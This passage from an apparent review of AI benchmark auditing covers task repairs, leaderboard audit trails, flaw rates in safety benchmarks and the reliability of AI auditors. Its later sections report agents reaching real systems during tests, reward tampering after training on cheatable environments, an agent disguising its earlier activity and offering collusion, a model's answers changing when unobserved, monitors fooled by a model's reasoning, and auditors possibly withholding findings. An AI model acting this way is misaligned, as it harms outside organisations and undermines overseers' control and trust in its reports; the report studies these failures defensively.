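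Repairing flawed tasks keeps the hard ones in the benchmark, but requires choosing whether to change the instructions or the tests. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, had already repaired the instructions of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks so that they stated what the tests check. Buchanan and colleagues repaired the same 11 but more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling an agent what the tests check can give away part of the answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues favored changing the instructions. The best choice seems to depend on the flaw. An instruction can specify an arbitrary file path without giving anything away, but mentioning an unusual case that the agent should have thought of gives away part of the answer.

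Repairs can also favour particular agents. Z.ai adapted the environments to Anthropic's Claude Code and reported that this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Z.ai also told agents in five tasks that they couldn't view images, which is wrong for many models. Version 2.1 contains no changes made for a particular scaffold.

Sometimes nobody can work out what the right answer should be. One ELT-Bench column marks posts by "the most influential user", but the reference answer marks those of two users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who rank around 306th. Three engineers independently wrote queries for this column and the 29 others with unreliable answers. On average, two engineers agreed with each other on 58% of the columns, and they agreed with the AI auditor's proposed corrections on 37%. The auditor was useful for detecting problems, but its corrections were no more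 trustworthy than the original answers, so Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* recommends testing a repair meant to stop cheating by checking whether an agent can still reach the leaked information in the environment where it runs. Reading the edited files isn't enough to confirm that the repair works.

Every repair or removal makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Buchanan and colleagues recommend releasing each revision as a numbered version, with a digital fingerprint of every task and a public record of the changes. Benchmarks that depend on outside software will need new versions regularly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) advises developers to decide during the design stage how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark.

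### Audit trails for leaderboards

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would explain how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the developers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

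According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the overall finding of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdicts or calculate how any model scores without the broken tasks. They can only derive limits such as the 34% above.

Wang and colleagues warn that someone could also use published verdicts to inflate a score, by excluding only the flagged tasks that their system fails. They therefore published the evidence for every finding and recalculated scores under fixed rules, such as excluding every task with a major flaw. An audit trail should include the exclusion rule and each agent's result on every task, so that readers can try other rules. It should also state whether the auditors examined passes as well as failures, which Ganhotra's list doesn't mention.

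Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a private programming benchmark without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. A company may have good reason to keep its tasks secret, such as preventing contamination, but it could still publish its error rates and let an outside auditor inspect a random sample of the tasks.

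## AI systems checking the safety tests that AI models must pass

Developers also use automatically graded tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and which safeguards it needs. OpenAI makes these decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can give a "false understanding of capabilities, misrepresenting safety cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If that argument relies on a test score, an error in the score can make its conclusion wrong.

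### Errors that make a model look safer than it is

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, so a false fail makes the model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose a developer adds stricter safeguards to any model that solves at least half of 20 hacking challenges. A model finds the right answer to 11 of them, but the graders reject two of those answers because the instructions left out the required format. The model scores 9 out of 20, and the developer releases it without the stricter safeguards.

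A good-behaviour test measures whether a model avoids doing harm when it has the chance, so a false pass makes the model look safer than it is. Suppose each of 100 tasks tempts an agent to email confidential files to an outsider, and the grader passes the agent unless a file arrives. The agent tries to send the files in 20 tasks, but the email program fails in five of them. The agent therefore passes 85% of the tasks, although it behaved well in only 80%. An agent that did nothing would score 100%, just as a do-nothing agent passes tau-bench's refusal tasks, so the benchmark also needs tasks in which the agent should act.

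The opposite errors are less dangerous, though they can lead to needless restrictions, so an auditor with limited time should start with the failures on dangerous-capability tests and the passes on good-behaviour tests. BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) are better suited to checking the failures, because their instructions mostly describe correct work that a grader rejects.

Training on flawed tasks can also make a model more dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its test environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since an ordinary training run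 also includes sound environments. Still, when Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of those in use for faults ranging from loopholes to broken tasks.

### Flaw rates in safety benchmarks

The survey by Wang and colleagues reported major flaws in 42.2% of 3,900 safety and alignment tasks from 22 benchmarks, the highest rate of any field it covered. Of ABA's findings in this field, 51% concerned grading. Wang and colleagues explain that these tasks often need complex answers, so their graders rely on judging models and scoring guides, which can be unreliable or incomplete.

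None of the findings that human reviewers checked came from a safety benchmark, so the 42.2% rests on the auditor's word alone. The figure also comes largely from a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Share with a reported major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| PrefCleanBench | 116 | 99% |
| BenchmarkCards | 200 | 98% |
| SeCodePLT | 200 | 88% |
| UMU-bench | 200 | 71% |
| InterMT | 200 | 70% |
| Artificial Hivemind | 500 | 51% |
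| BackdoorLLM | 500 | 44% |
| The other 15 | 1,984 | 19% |

Some of the highest rates have little bearing on release decisions. BenchmarkCards, for example, appears to be a collection of documents describing other benchmarks, not a test that a model takes. ABA reported far lower rates of major flaws in OS-Harm (7%), which tests agents that operate a computer, and in DeceptionBench (8%), although it reported minor flaws in another 55% of DeceptionBench's tasks.

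ABA's method also fits safety tests poorly. It checks whether competent developers could pass the tests from the instruction alone, but for a good-behaviour test it matters more whether the grader would detect bad behaviour. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, "success" can mean either that the attack worked or that the agent resisted it. ABA's first agent has to record which meaning applies, and it could get this wrong for the whole benchmark.

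The survey covers only public benchmarks, so it gives no flaw rate for the private tests that developers and their partners run before release. Even sound scores can be hard to interpret. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, notes that a "safety score" can measure whether a model leaks information, how safe its personalised answers are, or how safe its medical answers are.

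### Isolation as a quality requirement

In summer 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic has identified four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all in tests built by the same partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

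The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of 122 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that the agents did not escape from their test environment.

Isolation is part of a task's quality because both the grade and the safety of the test depend on it. If the instruction rules out internet access but the environment allows it, a model may pass in a way the test was not meant to measure. An auditor that only reads the instruction and the settings could miss this contradiction, so someone has to test the connection.

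Other flaws can make unauthorised actions more likely. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the intended limits. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

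- block internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation
- look for weaknesses in the isolation beforehand, under close supervision
- confirm that every task is solvable
- tell the model what is off limits, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond its limits.

AISI is adopting similar measures. It will require a reason for allowing internet access, monitor runs live, and check that tasks are correctly specified and solvable in the intended way. Several of these, such as confirming that a task is solvable, are ordinary quality checks.

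Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI now also stops any process that triggers a security alert unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule addresses a weakness in how staff responded to alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to suspicious activity by agents, but they decided not to stop the evaluation. The new rule helps when staff are unsure about an alert, but a process can still continue if they wrongly conclude that the alert is false.

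Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again serves as a known-flaw check, but with only four flaws, the 95% interval for recall is 51% to 100%. The scan might therefore still miss nearly half of such incidents.

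Checking existing tests also can't reveal that an important test is missing. Anthropic's pre-release testing gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether it was real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) likewise describes failures during internal use that the company's pre-release tests had missed. Both companies have since built new tests from these failures.

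### The argument against relying on AI auditors

An audit of a safety test is most useful if the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the faults of the model being tested. An AI auditor may not meet this condition. It may share the model's blind spots, the developer that runs it may prefer some findings to others, and it may refuse to examine dangerous material or withhold what it finds.

### Shared blind spots

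Different models miss some of the same flaws, as BenchGuard's five auditors did on BIXBench. Models from the same developer may also report similar problems. In the audit by Tu and colleagues, general complaints about grading made up 59% of GPT-5.4's unmatched findings, but only 23% and 20% of those from the two Gemini models. That comparison covers too few models to confirm the pattern.

The risk is greater when one model does several jobs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the test conversations and graded the answers. When a conversation tried to talk a model into helping with something harmful, Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer 1 for a clear refusal and up to 10 for concrete help. If Sonnet 4.6 doesn't recognise a certain kind of harmful help, it may neither test for it nor score it as harmful.

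An AI system that reads the tested model's reasoning can also adopt that model's mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote during its incident that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read models' reasoning, and they would have missed this incident because they accepted that claim. ABA reads similar records in trajectory mode and could be misled in the same way.

But some of these blind spots come from the context. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 individual outputs from its tools without the earlier record, the model was much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. An auditor should therefore examine the evidence before it reads the tested model's explanation.

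A model may tend to overlook flaws in a safety test exactly where it would itself behave badly, but none of these results shows this. Auditors from other developers would reduce the risk, and planted flaws can show by how much. If two auditors each miss 20% of the planted flaws and their misses are unrelated, about 4% of the flaws will get past both. If 15% get past both, the second auditor adds little.

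### The developer's interest in the result

Developers often control how others examine their tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore did not cover the alert of 27 June or how staff had handled it, though OpenAI disclosed the alert in its own report.

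Developers' own reviewers also make convenient mistakes. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, which may have encouraged the dismissals, but Anthropic doesn't identify a cause. Human review can therefore make an audit worse by overruling correct warnings from an AI auditor. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

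It is harder to show that developers look less carefully for flaws that benefit them. Their incentives differ between tests because removing false fails raises scores, which benefits a developer on a programming benchmark, but higher scores on a dangerous-capability test can lead to restrictions. OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench is a partial counterexample. OpenAI wanted to avoid underestimating its models' autonomy, but removing impossible tasks also improves the scores that a developer can advertise.

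The best response is to bring in outside evaluators and let them choose what to examine. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own AI search had missed, which contained the fourth incident.

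Outside evaluators can make mistakes too, as AISI's incident shows, so it helps to have several people check the same test. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of the 155 test cases and its grader. This would be much less practical for a benchmark with thousands of tasks.

### Refusals

Released models often have filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's filters, for example, block requests to write malware, and the company gives cybersecurity testers versions of its models with reduced safeguards. An AI system auditing a hacking test may trigger these filters when it reads or runs an attack, as an agent did on one Terminal-Bench 2 task.

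No one knows how many flaws auditors miss for this reason. A blocked request produces an error, but a model that avoids the dangerous part of a task without saying so can produce what looks like a clean result. Wang and colleagues instruct ABA's auditor to return an empty list if the evidence doesn't support a finding, and a model that never examined the attack could return the same empty list. An examiner could detect this by planting similar flaws in dangerous and harmless tasks and comparing the share that the auditor finds in each.

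Using a model with reduced safeguards as the auditor avoids many refusals, but it also creates a risk because the auditor could run code without its usual filters, like the agents in the 2026 incidents. Its environment would need the same isolation as the test it is auditing.

### Withheld findings

A model's reports can depend on who will read them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answers. In AISI's tests, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it, and one left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents.

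None of these agents was auditing a benchmark, so the idea that an AI auditor would deliberately leave out a flaw, for example to help a related model pass, is a conjecture. Honest mistakes are a more immediate concern, and they can be just as hard to see. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an audit of five safety benchmarks and records the errors in the audit's own procedure, which had not been visible in the reported numbers. The study tested only two models on 200 items, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

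People who review an AI auditor's findings can't catch flaws that it withheld or overlooked, so they also have to examine a random sample of the tasks it considered sound. Planting known flaws helps too, because the auditor's recall falls whether it withholds flaws or overlooks them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* describes a related benchmark, AuditBench, which measures how well AI investigators uncover hidden behaviours. The paper also argues that people too often assume that safety audits are good without testing them.

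An examiner could check whether an auditor is withholding flaws or simply missing them by planting comparable sets of flaws in tests described in two different ways. One description would present the test as a condition for releasing the auditor's successor, and the other would present it as a retired benchmark. If the auditor reported a smaller share of the planted flaws under the first description, that would suggest that the stakes affect what it reports. About 80 flaws under each description would be enough to reliably detect a drop from 80% to 60%. The experiment would fail if the auditor recognised the planted flaws and reported only those, so they would have to look like mistakes that benchmark authors really make.
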